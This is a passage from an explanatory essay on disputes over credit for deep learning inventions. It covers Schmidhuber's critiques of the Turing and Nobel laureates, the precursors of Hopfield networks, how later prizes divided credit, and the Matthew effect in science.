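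Hinton replied on Reddit. He wrote that arguing with Schmidhuber about credit only encouraged him, and that he would respond only once. Analytics India Magazine headlined its article with his main concession, *Geoff Hinton Agrees That He Didn't Invent Backpropagation*. Hinton explained that Rumelhart had invented the method independently, long after people in other fields, and that the group had failed to cite earlier inventors because it did not know the history. He claimed only to have shown clearly that backpropagation could learn interesting internal representations. He said this demonstration made the method popular and persuaded the referees at *Nature* to accept the 1986 letter.

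He also quoted an interview from a 2018 book in which he had already tried to correct the record. He ended by asking whether Schmidhuber would like to do the same about who invented LSTM. The question was pointed because Hochreiter had worked out most of LSTM as Schmidhuber's student.

In his response, Schmidhuber called the personal remarks ad hominem and noted that Hinton had answered only one of the six points. He also argued that if Hinton agreed that Honda's statement about backpropagation was false, he should ask the foundation to correct it.

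Hinton's answer is convincing on backpropagation, since he had disclaimed the invention in print before the Honda Prize and before ACM announced the Turing Award. He did not rebut Schmidhuber's other five points, whatever their merits. The demand that he correct Honda is reasonable but unusual, since few scientists check the wording of press releases about them. As for LSTM, Schmidhuber does credit Hochreiter's thesis by name and date in his histories, although Hinton hinted that he had kept silent about it.

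### The attack on the Turing Award

In October 2019, about six months after ACM's announcement, Schmidhuber began publicising his own account of deep learning's origins. *Deep Learning* (2019), subtitled "Our Miraculous Year 1990–1991", attributes many of the ideas behind the deep learning revolution to work his Munich group published "within fewer than 12 months". He used the phrase *annus mirabilis*, which historians of science usually reserve for Newton in 1666 and Einstein in 1905.

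Schmidhuber's direct attack on the award followed in 2021, the year Bengio and colleagues published their Turing Lecture. He announced its third version to a machine learning mailing list in June 2022. In *Scientific Integrity and the History of Deep Learning*, Schmidhuber (2022) described the attack as a "point-for-point critique of factual errors" in ACM's justification, and as a critique of the lecture too. ACM had linked the award to recent breakthroughs in computer vision, speech recognition, language processing and robotics. Schmidhuber argued that many of these breakthroughs depended on methods from outside the laureates' laboratories, including LSTM.

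Schmidhuber developed the text through what he calls massive open online peer review, in which he posts a draft, invites specialists to send corrections and missing references, and issues new versions. His 2015 survey went through the same process, and by his account it became the most cited article in the history of the journal *Neural Networks*. The method works well for finding forgotten papers but less well for testing his interpretation of them, because he decides which criticisms to accept.

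The four additions that Schmidhuber highlighted in the third version all concerned other people's work. Two covered Amari's use of gradient descent and Fukushima's rectified unit and convolutional design. Another covered the physicists Wilhelm Lenz and Ernst Ising, who described a network that did not learn in the 1920s. Amari made it learn in 1972, and researchers later called this kind of design the Hopfield network. The last covered Rosenblatt, who in about 1960 used a hidden layer with fixed random weights and trained only the output layer. Others later revived this method under the name "extreme learning machines".

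This list is evidence against the common accusation that Schmidhuber cares only about credit for his own work. Several of the people he defends worked in Japan or the Soviet Union and had few advocates in the English-speaking world. His research on them has been useful even to people who reject his conclusions.

ACM has apparently never answered the critique in public, although it replied within weeks to the 2021 open letter about Jeffrey Ullman. It had a practical reason not to answer, because any detailed reply would have meant explaining a confidential decision or ruling on who invented what. But ACM could have corrected or defended the factual claims in its press release, such as LeCun being the "first to train" a convolutional network on handwritten digits, without revealing anything about the committee.

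The published GAN paper, on which Bengio was the last author, discusses predictability minimisation. This is his only known response on a question of priority.

### Munich, 1991

Schmidhuber published another report on the laureates in December 2023. In its title, which begins *How 3 Turing Awardees Republished Key Methods and Ideas*, he accuses them of not crediting the people who came up with these. In 2025 he wrote notes on individual inventions, including convolutional networks and residual learning.

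On 18 June 2026 Schmidhuber gathered the claims for his own group into a long note, *Munich 1991: the Roots of the Current AI Boom*. The note connects four dates with techniques now in wide use. Andreas Maier, a computer scientist at the University of Erlangen–Nuremberg, describes it in detail in *Five Months in Munich* (2026), an article he wrote with some help from AI.

| Date in 1991 | Work in Munich | Later technique |
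|---|---|---|
| 26 March | A network that programs another network's fast weights | Transformers |
| 30 April | A stack of recurrent networks, pre-trained without labels; distillation | Pre-training of language models; distilled models such as DeepSeek-R1 |
| 15 June | Hochreiter's thesis | LSTM, highway networks and ResNet |
| 31 August | Two networks trained against each other | GANs |

Distillation means training one network to imitate another, and developers now use it to turn large models into smaller, cheaper ones. In Schmidhuber's version, the lower network in his stack learned to predict the internal activity of the upper one, so that it could do the upper network's job. The lower network was also retrained on its earlier tasks so that it would not forget them.

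David Ha, the head of the Tokyo company Sakana AI, claimed in a preface that "virtually every core building block" of modern systems appeared within a few months of 1991. This is an exaggeration, since Schmidhuber himself dates backpropagation to 1970 and convolutional networks to 1979. Ha is also an ally who wrote a well-known paper with Schmidhuber in 2018 and credits him with deeply shaping his thinking.

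In the note, Schmidhuber states that the two most cited papers of all time are "directly based on the work of 1991". He gets this ranking by counting only citations from a three-year period and leaving out manuals. The claim that the papers are "directly based" on the 1991 work is more doubtful, because a mathematical resemblance does not show that the later researchers started from the older work.

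### The argument in three premises

The individual cases all rest on the same general argument, which Schmidhuber set out at the start of his 2015 critique:

1. Whoever first publishes a method is its inventor. Someone who later makes it popular deserves credit for that, but not for the invention.
2. A person who reinvents something without knowing of the original has done nothing wrong, but must make the history clear after learning of it.
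3. The laureates learned of the earlier work and did not make this clear.

If all three are true, the laureates let other people's inventions pass as their own, and ACM rewarded them for it.

The first premise is fine as a rule, but publication dates settle a dispute only when both publications contain the same thing. They can settle who first computed gradients backwards, but not whether a GAN is a form of artificial curiosity, because people disagree about which features of a GAN matter. Schmidhuber wants machine learning to adopt the "honor code" of mathematics. A theorem has an exact statement, so two mathematicians can usually agree on whether they have proved the same one. A machine learning method combines choices about the network, its training and its data, and nobody has established how many of these must match for two methods to count as the same.

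Hardly anyone disputes the second premise. Rumelhart came close to accepting it in 1995, when he admitted that his group should perhaps have done better scholarship. It is unclear how much correction is enough. Hinton said in an interview for a book about AI that he had not invented backpropagation, but far more people read press releases and encyclopaedia entries than such interviews.

Schmidhuber himself eventually passed this test. For years he said LeCun was the first to train a convolutional network by backpropagation, but he later named Wei Zhang as the first.

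The third premise is true in some cases and false in others. Before June 2015, the laureates may not have known of Linnainmaa, whose thesis hardly anyone had cited. Once LeCun had replied to a critique that named Linnainmaa, he could no longer cite ignorance as an excuse. But the *Nature* review had already discussed Fukushima, and Goodfellow, Bengio and their co-authors added a discussion of Schmidhuber's work after a reviewer raised it. So the laureates did not stay completely silent, contrary to Schmidhuber's description. They corrected the record in places, usually briefly and sometimes inaccurately, but did less than he asks for.

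### Missing citations and plagiarism

Schmidhuber makes two accusations that need very different evidence. The milder one is that the laureates failed to cite relevant work. To prove it, he has to show that an earlier publication contained the same or nearly the same result, that a later paper did not cite it, and that the later researchers knew of it or could reasonably have found it. He has often done this. The 1986 letter on backpropagation did not cite Linnainmaa or Werbos, and the AlexNet paper did not cite Fukushima's rectified unit.

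Plagiarism is much more serious. US federal policy defines it as appropriating another person's ideas, results or words without giving appropriate credit, and a finding of misconduct requires that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. A critic therefore has to show that the accused knew of the earlier work and took something from it. Evidence would include a draft, a letter, a mistake or unusual notation that appears in both works, or a witness who saw the person reading the earlier paper.

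No evidence has come to light that any of the three copied earlier work. For backpropagation, there is good evidence against copying. Several people found the method independently, and Hinton at first argued that it would not work, which he would have been unlikely to do if he were copying it.

Schmidhuber avoids this problem by using a broader definition. In a December 2024 statement, which the engineering forum page *Plagiarism in Nobel prize award on Artificial intelligence* reproduces, he argued that Hinton and John Hopfield had republished work by Ivakhnenko and Amari without citing it. He added that they also left the originals out of later surveys, "thus turning what may have been unintentional plagiarism into a deliberate form". The statement was about the Nobel Prize in Physics, but in it he applied the second premise of his case against the Turing laureates.

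This argument has some merit. A scientist who knows that a result is someone else's and keeps presenting it as new is being dishonest, however innocently he first reached it. But his later silence doesn't change how he reached it, and it may have other explanations. A survey writer may honestly but wrongly think the older work is different or too minor to include. To show deliberate plagiarism, even in his own sense of the word, Schmidhuber would need a passage in which a laureate claimed an invention as his own after learning that it was not. Hinton's statements on backpropagation are the opposite of such a claim. The evidence supports a charge of careless and self-centred citation, but not of plagiarism.

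### What other researchers think

Gary Marcus sides with Schmidhuber on the main principle. In *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, he writes that Werbos was bad at marketing his work but that "good marketing does not imply priority". He compares the populariser to Voltaire, who spread Newton's discoveries in continental Europe but did not make them. The comparison is right about priority but undersells the laureates. Hinton and LeCun ran experiments that answered questions Werbos and Linnainmaa had left open, whereas Voltaire made no notable discovery in physics.

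Dettmers (2017), a machine learning researcher, argues that an idea, its communication and its implementation are equally important. This would satisfy neither side, because Schmidhuber reserves the title of inventor for the person with the idea, and LeCun gives most of the honour to the person who makes it work. The three probably should not count equally in every case, but Dettmers is right that an idea nobody hears of and nobody builds has little effect.

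Many researchers think Schmidhuber exaggerates how closely later work resembles earlier work. After his public exchange with Goodfellow in 2016, the research community "largely sided with Goodfellow", according to Analytics India Magazine. Schmidhuber replied, "Not the part of the community that counts!" He added that a peer-reviewed paper, which was his own, had shown he was right and that nobody had challenged it. But its referees could check the mathematics more easily than the history, and his opponents may not have bothered to answer it.

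A common objection is that a new method can resemble an old paper without owing anything to it, because different people meet the same problems, try the same obvious remedies and adjust them until one works. This is often true, and it is a good defence against a charge of copying, but a poor excuse for not citing the paper once someone has pointed it out. Part of a researcher's job is to know what others have already done.

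Maier tries to be fair to both sides. He finds none of the claims in the 2026 note new, but he accepts that the mathematics behind today's methods goes back further than the usual citations suggest. He rejects both the view that the Munich group invented the Transformer in 1991 and the view that its 1991 work was only a vague precursor. He also insists that the people who got these methods working at scale were "not mere technicians implementing old blueprints". But he defends the Munich group against the complaint that its experiments were small, since computing was too expensive in 1991 for larger ones.

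Maier's position is sensible, but he is a little generous to Schmidhuber when he treats ResNet as a highway network with its gates set to 1. That description is true only of the general form of the design.

Schmidhuber would probably persuade more people if he claimed less. His case for LSTM is very strong, and few experts would deny it. When he lists it with his claims to the Transformer and GANs, readers who doubt those claims may discount the whole list.

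### Passed over or excluded?

Nominations are secret, so nobody outside the process can show that the committee compared Schmidhuber's work with the laureates' and passed him over because it preferred theirs, or that somebody excluded him for other reasons, such as his manner or his quarrel with the winners.

Schmidhuber's absence has ordinary explanations. No Turing Award has gone to more than three people, and Hinton, LeCun and Bengio were an obvious group to nominate because they had run a research programme together. Including Schmidhuber would have meant breaking with custom or dropping one of them. Anyone nominating him for LSTM would also have had to consider Hochreiter, who has the better claim to it.

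Schmidhuber may have lost support because of his critiques. They had been public for more than three years when nominations closed, and in them he attacked some of the people best placed to write letters for him. This is a reasonable guess, but there is no evidence for it.

Two events count against the idea that the field as a whole had blacklisted Schmidhuber, though neither shows what ACM's committee did. In July 2015, a month after his critique of the *Nature* review, he sat on a six-man panel with LeCun and Bengio at a workshop on deep learning. Cho, an organiser who had been working in Bengio's group, writes in *Brief Summary of the Panel Discussion at DL Workshop @ICML 2015* that the organisers chose the panellists after weeks of discussion and wanted a balance between universities and companies. In 2016 the IEEE, a large engineering society, gave Schmidhuber its Neural Networks Pioneer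 Award.

### His standing in 2026

Schmidhuber still works at KAUST and IDSIA. On 24 September 2026, Sakana AI announced that he would also be its chief scientific adviser, travel to Tokyo regularly and help guide its new laboratory for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves its own ability to improve. The company called him "universally recognized" as the father of modern AI. LeCun would not agree, and the newspaper headline the company linked to as support shows only that people use the phrase.

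In the same month, Schmidhuber (2026) also claimed priority for recursive self-improvement, in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*. He wrote that his 1987 diploma thesis contained the first concrete algorithms for it. One of them used a process modelled on evolution to breed computer programs, then applied that process to itself to breed better ways of breeding programs. He acknowledged that the mathematician I. J. Good had written about self-improving machines in the 1960s, but called Good's remarks "informal and speculative" and noted that Good had no concrete algorithms. LeCun had dismissed the forerunners of backpropagation on similar grounds in 2015, although Linnainmaa, unlike Good, had published working code.

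## How have later prizes divided the credit?

Since 2022, Hinton has shared four major prizes for neural network research, three of them with LeCun and Bengio. The larger groups of winners also included people who had supplied chips and data. Fukushima, Linnainmaa, Werbos, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber each have a strong claim to one of the basic methods, but none of them won any of the four prizes. Most of the five have won more specialised honours. In 2025, Amari won an unshared Kyoto Prize, one of Japan's most prestigious awards.

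| Prize | Winners | Stated reason | How many can share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princess of Asturias Award, 2022 | Hinton, LeCun, Bengio, Demis Hassabis | Advancing AI and "its full integration in society" | At least seven, as in 2021 |
| Nobel Prize in Physics, 2024 | John Hopfield, Hinton | "Foundational discoveries and inventions" for machine learning with neural networks | Three |
| VinFuture Grand Prize, 2024 | Bengio, Hinton, Jensen Huang, LeCun, Fei-Fei Li | "Transformational contributions" to deep learning | At least six, as in 2026 |
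| Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering, 2025 | Bengio, Bill Dally, Hinton, Hopfield, Huang, LeCun, Li | "Seminal contributions" to modern machine learning | Ten |
| Turing Award, 2024 | Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton | Foundations of reinforcement learning | No published limit, but never more than three |

The Spanish jury gave one reason for honoring all four winners and did not separate their contributions, according to the Princess of Asturias Awards' *Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Demis Hassabis* (2022). Hassabis runs DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Yoshua Bengio, fellow AI pioneers, honored with Spain’s Princess of Asturias Award* (2022), from Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, credits Hassabis with a model that combined a neural network with the power of a programmable computer. This appears to be DeepMind's differentiable neural computer of 2016. Alex Graves,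 a former student of Schmidhuber, was the first author of the paper on that model, and Hassabis was the last. Bengio described the advances as "a collective effort" that included students and collaborators.

Barto and Sutton's award differs from the others because it was for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, with or without a neural network. ACM paid more attention to history than it had in 2019, apparently without diminishing the winners. Its announcement mentioned that in 1950 Turing had proposed training machines with rewards, and that later that decade Arthur Samuel had written a draughts program that learned by playing against itself.

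Three of these prizes went to work in other fields in 2026. ACM gave its latest Turing Award for quantum information. Six ocean researchers shared the $3 million VinFuture prize, according to Tuoi Tre News' *6 scientists share $3mn VinFuture 2026 Grand Prize for ocean research* (2026). Francis Halzen won the physics Nobel for his work on the IceCube neutrino detector, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2026* (2026). His prize has a faint connection to neural networks, because in 2024 the Nobel committee cited a neural network analysis of IceCube data as an example of how the technology helps physics.

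### What the Nobel committee credited

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) divided 11 million kronor equally between Hopfield and Hinton. According to its press release, Hopfield "created an associative memory" and Hinton "invented a method that can autonomously find properties in data". The method was the Boltzmann machine, which Hinton based on Hopfield's network. The release does not mention anyone who worked with either man.

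The Nobel committee gave a fuller account in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024). It named Sejnowski as Hinton's partner on the Boltzmann machine and conceded that the machine was "initially of limited use". Much of the case for Hinton therefore depends on his later work on the restricted Boltzmann machine. The committee called his pre-trained networks of 2006 a "milestone" on the way to deep learning, but noted that other methods later replaced this kind of pre-training. It did not cite Smolensky, who had proposed the restricted machine.

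The committee described the history of backpropagation more accurately than most press offices have. It wrote that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams "reinvented" a scheme that others had applied to "related problems", and it cited Linnainmaa's thesis and Werbos's 1982 paper. "Related problems" is a fair description of Linnainmaa's work but not of Werbos's paper, which applied the method to neural networks. The committee thought it more important that the three had trained networks with a hidden layer on tasks that networks without one cannot do.

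The committee also traced convolutional networks to Fukushima and credited LSTM to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, none of whom appears in ACM's press release. The committee left out Ivakhnenko, Waibel and Zhang. More surprisingly, it left out AlexNet, so neither Krizhevsky nor Sutskever appears in the text or references. Hopfield or Hinton was an author of 13 of the 52 works cited, a smaller share than the laureates gave their own work in their history of the field.

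The Boltzmann machine suits a physics prize because it is the part of Hinton's work that owes most to physics. Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks’ physics roots* links both winners' work to physics, comparing neural networks to physical systems in which many simple parts together produce unexpected behaviour. LeCun and Bengio had done no comparable work drawing on physics, which probably explains why they did not share this prize.

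It is harder to explain why Sejnowski didn't share the Nobel Prize. The rules allow up to three winners and the Academy chose only two, so the limit cannot have kept him out. He trained as a physicist and was Hinton's equal partner on the Boltzmann machine. The Nobel archives, which might show the committee's reasons, stay closed for 50 years.

### How a Hopfield network works

A Hopfield network stores patterns and recovers them from damaged copies. It has the same on–off units and two-way weights as a Boltzmann machine, and every pair of units is connected. To update unit i, the program adds up the weights of its connections to the units that are on:

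h_i = Σ_j w_ij s_j

Here s_j is the state of unit j. Unit i switches on if h_i is above zero and off otherwise. The program updates one unit at a time, in random order, until no unit changes state.

Storing a pattern takes a single step. The weight between two units goes up by 1 if they are in the same state in the pattern and down by 1 if they are not. For a pattern of four pixels in which only the first three are on, the three weights among those pixels become 1, and their weights to the fourth pixel become −1.

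Suppose the program then starts from a damaged copy in which only the first two pixels are on. The third receives 1 + 1 = 2 and switches on. The fourth receives −2 or less and stays off. The first two receive at least 1 each and stay on, so the network has restored the pattern.

Hopfield explained why this works by giving every state of the network an energy. The energy is minus the sum of the weights between units that are both on, which is the Boltzmann machine's formula without the biases. In the example, it falls from −1 to −3. Switching a unit on lowers the energy by h_i, and the rule allows this only when h_i is positive. Switching it off raises the energy by h_i, which the rule allows only when h_i is zero or negative. The energy therefore never increases, and the network must eventually stop in a state where no single switch can lower it. Hopfield compared such states to valleys in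 a landscape, with the stored patterns at the bottom.

The network can hold only about 14 unrelated patterns for every 100 units before they interfere with one another, though Hopfield and others later found designs that hold many more. In 1984 Hopfield showed that units with values between 0 and 1 behave in much the same way. He and David Tank then used such a network to look for good solutions to difficult optimisation problems by choosing weights that gave better solutions a lower energy.

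### Magnets, Amari and Little

The energy formula comes from the physics of magnets. In the model that Wilhelm Lenz and Ernst Ising developed in the 1920s, each atom is a tiny magnet that points up or down, and the energy depends on which neighbours point the same way. Hopfield himself pointed out that his network was mathematically equivalent to an Ising model. But in an ordinary magnet, the coupling is equally strong between all neighbours, so the energy is lowest when all the atoms point up or all point down. Such a system cannot store a picture, so someone had to make the couplings depend on what the network was supposed to remember.

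In 1972 Amari described a network of threshold units that learns patterns and stores them as stable states, and he analysed how well it could recall them despite noise. His network could also learn sequences of patterns, which Hopfield's cannot do in its basic form because its energy keeps falling until it settles into a stable state. Another Japanese researcher, Kaoru Nakano, published an associative memory in the same year.

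In Amari's network all the units update at once, which can stop it from settling. If two units have a connection of weight 1 and only one of them is on, updating both together turns the first off and the second on, and the next update reverses this, so they keep swapping forever. Under Hopfield's rule, which updates one unit at a time, they settle immediately.

By 1974, the American physicist William Little had applied the mathematics of magnets to neural networks. He treated the firing of neurons as partly random, with noise in the role of temperature, and asked when a brain could stay in one state for a long time. His 1974 paper concentrated on these persistent states rather than learning, but in 1978 he and Gordon Shaw analysed how memories are stored. Little's use of randomness also anticipated the Boltzmann machine, although his model had no hidden units to train.

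Amari therefore has a strong claim to priority for a network that learns patterns as stable states, and Little has one for the detailed comparison with magnets. Hopfield's main contribution was to combine these ideas with an energy function and an updating rule that guarantee the network will settle into a stable state. He also attracted physicists to the subject, and they soon worked out the network's properties with methods they already had. The name "Hopfield network" is reasonable for the whole design but misleading when applied to the basic idea.

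The Nobel committee knew about this earlier work and cited six references, including Nakano's paper, Amari's 1972 paper and two of Little's, in a single sentence on models inspired by magnetic systems. But the researchers' names appear only in the bibliography, so a reader of the text would assume that Hopfield had started almost from nothing. The Inamori Foundation, which awards the Kyoto Prize, credited Amari more directly. It wrote in *Shun-ichi Amari* (2025) that his research on networks in the early 1970s "influenced the development of Hopfield networks", though it gave no evidence that Hopfield had used it.

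### The arguments over the Nobel

In his December 2024 statement, Schmidhuber called the award "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism". He repeated the charge in March 2025 in an online thread, *IAIFI Research Panel* (2025), about a public discussion at an American institute for AI and physics. *Plagiarism in Nobel prize award on Artificial intelligence* reports that he also claimed Hopfield and Hinton had created "none of the important algorithms" of modern AI.

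He is right that Amari preceded Hopfield, but this is weak evidence of plagiarism. Their networks share a central idea but update differently, and nobody has produced evidence that Hopfield copied anything. His complaint about Ivakhnenko applies more to the committee than to the winners. The committee praised Hinton's layer-by-layer training without mentioning Ivakhnenko's very different method from 40 years earlier, and a history of the subject should have included both.

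Current systems do make little direct use of Hopfield networks or Boltzmann machines. But Schmidhuber's claim about the important algorithms is hard to reconcile with how he argues for his own credit. In 2020 Hochreiter's group in Linz showed that a modern, continuous version of the Hopfield network performs the same calculation as attention in a Transformer. If mathematical equivalence is enough to give Schmidhuber a share of the credit for the Transformer, Hopfield deserves a share too.

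Marcus complained that the citation seemed to honour Hinton for inventing backpropagation, "but, well, he didn't". This is a misreading, because the press release does not mention backpropagation, and the committee wrote in its background paper that Hinton and his colleagues had reinvented it. Marcus had a better objection when he asked how Hinton's work had advanced physics. The committee's examples, such as the search for the Higgs boson, mostly show physicists using neural networks as a tool. But Marcus called that year's chemistry prize "a slam dunk". Hassabis and John Jumper shared half of it for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

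Marcus also quoted Stephen Hanson, whom he described as a long-time defender of Hinton. Hanson agreed with the critics that the committee "didn't know" the history of neural networks very well. His criticism is somewhat more credible because he is on Hinton's side, though he has a grievance of his own over dropout. But the committee's bibliography cites Linnainmaa, Amari and Little, which suggests instead that the committee had found much of the history and did not think it important enough to tell.

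Stephen Grossberg, a pioneer of mathematical models of the brain, wrote in *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes* (October 2024) that he had published the equations of Hopfield's 1984 network between 1967 and 1972. He added that he and Michael Cohen had published the network's Liapunov function before Hopfield did. A Liapunov function is a quantity that can only fall as the system runs, and Hopfield's energy is an example.

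Sara Solla, a physicist, replied on the same mailing list that Grossberg had ignored Hopfield's more famous paper of April 1982. Cohen and Grossberg's paper reached its journal that August. She also gave citation counts of 27,946 for Hopfield's paper and 3,344 for Cohen and Grossberg's. Grossberg answered that he and Cohen had first submitted their result in 1980, to a journal that closed and lost track of the manuscript. He argued that Hopfield's 1982 version was merely a discrete form of the same mathematics.

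By publication date, each side has priority for one network. Hopfield was first with the energy function for on-off units, in 1982, and Cohen and Grossberg were first with a general one for continuous units, in 1983. The 1980 submission might show that they had the result earlier, but it did not make the result public. Solla's citation counts are evidence of influence, not priority. Grossberg's statement that he "was told" Hopfield knew of his work is hearsay.

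### Chips and datasets

The two prizes with the most winners also recognised work on hardware and data. Vietnam's VinFuture Prize honoured Huang for his work on graphics chips and Li for the ImageNet dataset, according to the VinFuture Prize's *2024 VinFuture Grand Prize Laureates Honored* (2025). Two months later, Britain's Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering honoured all five VinFuture winners, along with Hopfield and Dally. The QEPrize's *Modern Machine Learning innovators win 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering* (2025) describes algorithms, hardware and datasets as the three "core pillars" of the field.

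This describes what made AlexNet possible in 2012 better than ACM's account does. But the wider prizes still chose leaders to stand for large teams. Huang is the head of the chip company Nvidia, and Dally is its chief scientist. Neither prize included Ian Buck, who led the development of CUDA, the software that made Nvidia's chips convenient for general calculation; Jia Deng, first author on the ImageNet paper; or Krizhevsky, whose code trained AlexNet. Viola Vogel, a judge for the British prize, said the panel was most impressed by "how large teams, not just one person" had made the advances possible, yet only seven people shared that prize.

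The British rules come closest to addressing the complaint about ACM. They allow up to ten winners and tell the judges to consider whether anyone else "might claim to have had a pivotal role". ACM's published criteria contain no such instruction. The judges still left three places empty, although Fukushima, Amari and Hochreiter were all alive and could have filled them. Perhaps nobody had nominated them. Whatever the reason, the limit of ten did not help the people whose claims rest on having published first.

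It did not produce more careful wording either. Almost five years after Hinton publicly said he did not invent backpropagation, the QEPrize's *Professor Geoffrey Hinton* describes him as "one of the researchers who introduced the backpropagation algorithm", the same phrase used in his university biography. The VinFuture Prize's *Professor Geoffrey Everest Hinton* is more accurate, because it credits the 1986 paper with demonstrating what networks could represent when trained by backpropagation, and it names Rumelhart and Williams.

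### Honours for other researchers

Researchers outside these groups have also won substantial prizes. Amari's Kyoto Prize came with 100 million yen (Kyoto Prize, 2025), which was then about $650,000 and more than Hinton's half of the Nobel. The Inamori Foundation honoured Amari for his whole career, including his 1967 work on learning and his creation of information geometry, which applies the geometry of curved spaces to statistics. He had already received the IEEE's Neural Networks Pioneer Award in 1992, 24 years before Schmidhuber, and Japan's Order of Culture in 2019.

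Fukushima won the Bower Award of the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia in 2021 for the work that led to convolutional networks. Werbos received the IEEE's Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2022, partly for backpropagation. Hinton had won it in 2014. Hochreiter received the Hermann von Helmholtz Award at a neural networks conference in Rome in 2025, according to *Hermann von Helmholtz Award* from JKU, his university in Austria. Schmidhuber, his supervisor, had won it in 2013, although Hochreiter did the most to invent LSTM.

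Sejnowski shared the 2024 Brain Prize, a Danish neuroscience award, with Larry Abbott and Haim Sompolinsky. It was announced seven months before the Nobel and was for theoretical work on the brain, not for the Boltzmann machine.

Most of these honours are well known only to specialists. They show that experts had noticed the work, but they did little to change the popular story that three "godfathers" created deep learning.

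Some awards have avoided choosing a leader by honouring a paper. The ResNet paper won China's $1 million Future Science Prize in 2023, and all four authors shared it, including Jian Sun, who had died the year before. The GAN paper won a 2024 Test of Time Award from a leading machine learning conference, and Goodfellow shared it with all seven of his co-authors. This is a fairer way to reward a single result, although it still depends on choosing the right paper.

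Ivakhnenko, who died in 2007, and Rumelhart, who died in 2011, were ineligible for the later Nobel and Queen Elizabeth Prizes, which are for living people. The Rumelhart Prize, named after him, is for theoretical work on the human mind, and Hinton was its first winner, in 2001. Linnainmaa does not seem to have won any comparable award.

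## Why does credit collect on a few names?

Credit for neural networks has collected on a few names partly because scientists pay more attention to work by people they have heard of, and partly because prizes go to only a few people. Sociologists described both processes in the 1960s, and later researchers measured them. The effects are real but probably too small to explain on their own why the public came to see Hinton, LeCun and Bengio as the founders of deep learning. The three also had well-placed employers, good timing and a good story.

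### Many people make the same discovery

In 1922 two sociologists listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that several people had made independently. The American sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961) that all discoveries are in principle of this kind, and that those made only once are the ones that need a special explanation. University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science* illustrates this with the physicist Henry Cavendish. Many of his results were unknown after his death and other people found them again, so they cannot have depended on his particular genius. Merton (1963) noted that historians, lawyers, engineers and Marxists, among others, had all pointed out multiple discovery "time and again".

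Backpropagation fits the theory well, since at least half a dozen people reached it independently. As early as 1988, LeCun wrote in a paper that some algorithms in control engineering were so similar to it that "one could credit Pontryagin (among others) for its discovery" (quoted in Mikel Olazaran, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, 1991). Lev Pontryagin was a Soviet mathematician who worked on optimal control in the 1950s. The vanishing gradient also fits, because Hochreiter and Bengio's group each worked it out within a few years of each other.

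Merton's theory explains why there are so many claimants, but not why one of them gets the credit. It is also hard to refute, because if only one person made a discovery, a supporter can say that others would have made it too if the first report had not stopped them from trying. The theory does weaken any claim that the field depended on a particular person, such as Linnainmaa or Rumelhart.

### The Matthew effect

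Merton's better-known explanation came from the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly told her that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little for similar work. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), Merton named this after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew that says those who have will be given more. He found it both when people of unequal fame write a paper together and when they make the same discovery separately.

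Laureates' efforts to share credit do little to prevent this. Zuckerman found that laureates often let a junior colleague's name go first, but one told her, "If my name is last, people will credit me anyway for the whole thing."

This fairly describes what happened to several of the papers behind the Turing Award. Hinton's name came last on the AlexNet paper, and Bengio's came last on the papers that introduced attention and GANs, but ACM listed all three results as accomplishments of the last author. The effect has also helped Schmidhuber, the supervisor and second author on LSTM, who won the Helmholtz award 12 years before Hochreiter did.

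The 1986 work on backpropagation fits this explanation less well, because Hinton was not yet famous and Rumelhart was the first author of both papers. Hinton's share of the credit grew later, along with his reputation. Merton described a similar pattern, based on accounts from Nobel laureates. When a junior author goes on to do important work, they said, he or she also gets more recognition for earlier joint papers, because people reconsider who must have had the ideas. Rumelhart died a year before AlexNet, so he could not benefit in this way.

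Merton did not think the effect was wholly bad. Scientists read very little of what their colleagues publish, and one survey he cited found that a given chemist read about half a per cent of the articles in chemistry journals. A famous name helps readers decide what to look at, and one laureate feared that if he left his name off a student's paper, nobody would read it. Werbos's thesis suffered from this kind of neglect. When well-known researchers promoted neural networks, they took more than their share of the credit, but they also got people to read about the subject.

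### How large is the effect?

The laureates' testimony is fairly credible because it goes against their interest, but it cannot show how strong the effect is. Citation counts alone cannot either, since famous scientists may write better papers. In *Matthew* (2012), Azoulay, Stuart and Wang avoided this problem by studying papers that scientists published before they became more famous.

They followed 424 American life scientists who became investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a wealthy foundation whose appointments are a major honour. For each paper from before the appointment, they looked for a twin by someone who had won an early-career prize but had not become an investigator. The twin had to come from the same journal and year, have about the same number of authors, and have gained citations at nearly the same rate until the appointment. They found twins for 3,636 papers,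 just under half.

The appointment could not have improved a paper already in print, so any citation gap that opened afterwards was probably due to the author's new status. Papers two or more years old gained almost no extra citations. Those from the year before the appointment gained about 24 extra citations over the next ten years, while papers in the control group averaged 68 in total. An extra 24 would move a paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile. Azoulay and colleagues had expected a larger effect.

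The study also shows that a careless comparison can easily exaggerate the effect. When the researchers compared papers written after the appointment, matching the scientists but not the journals, the investigators had a clear and lasting lead. That lead shrank by more than a third when both papers had to come from the same journal.

Status mattered most when readers had little else to judge a paper by. The gain was about twice as large for papers in less prestigious journals, and it was also larger for papers on new subjects. In MIT News' *How the Matthew Effect helps some scientific papers gain popularity*, Azoulay says the effect was "much more pronounced when there was more reason to be uncertain".

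If computer science works the same way, the Turing Award added few citations to papers from 1986 or 1998, which specialists had judged long before. But journalists and the public cannot judge a paper on recurrent networks, so they rely on the names. The study did not cover these readers, who have far more reason to be uncertain than life scientists reading in their own field, so the effect on them could well be much larger.

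### Prizes go to prizewinners

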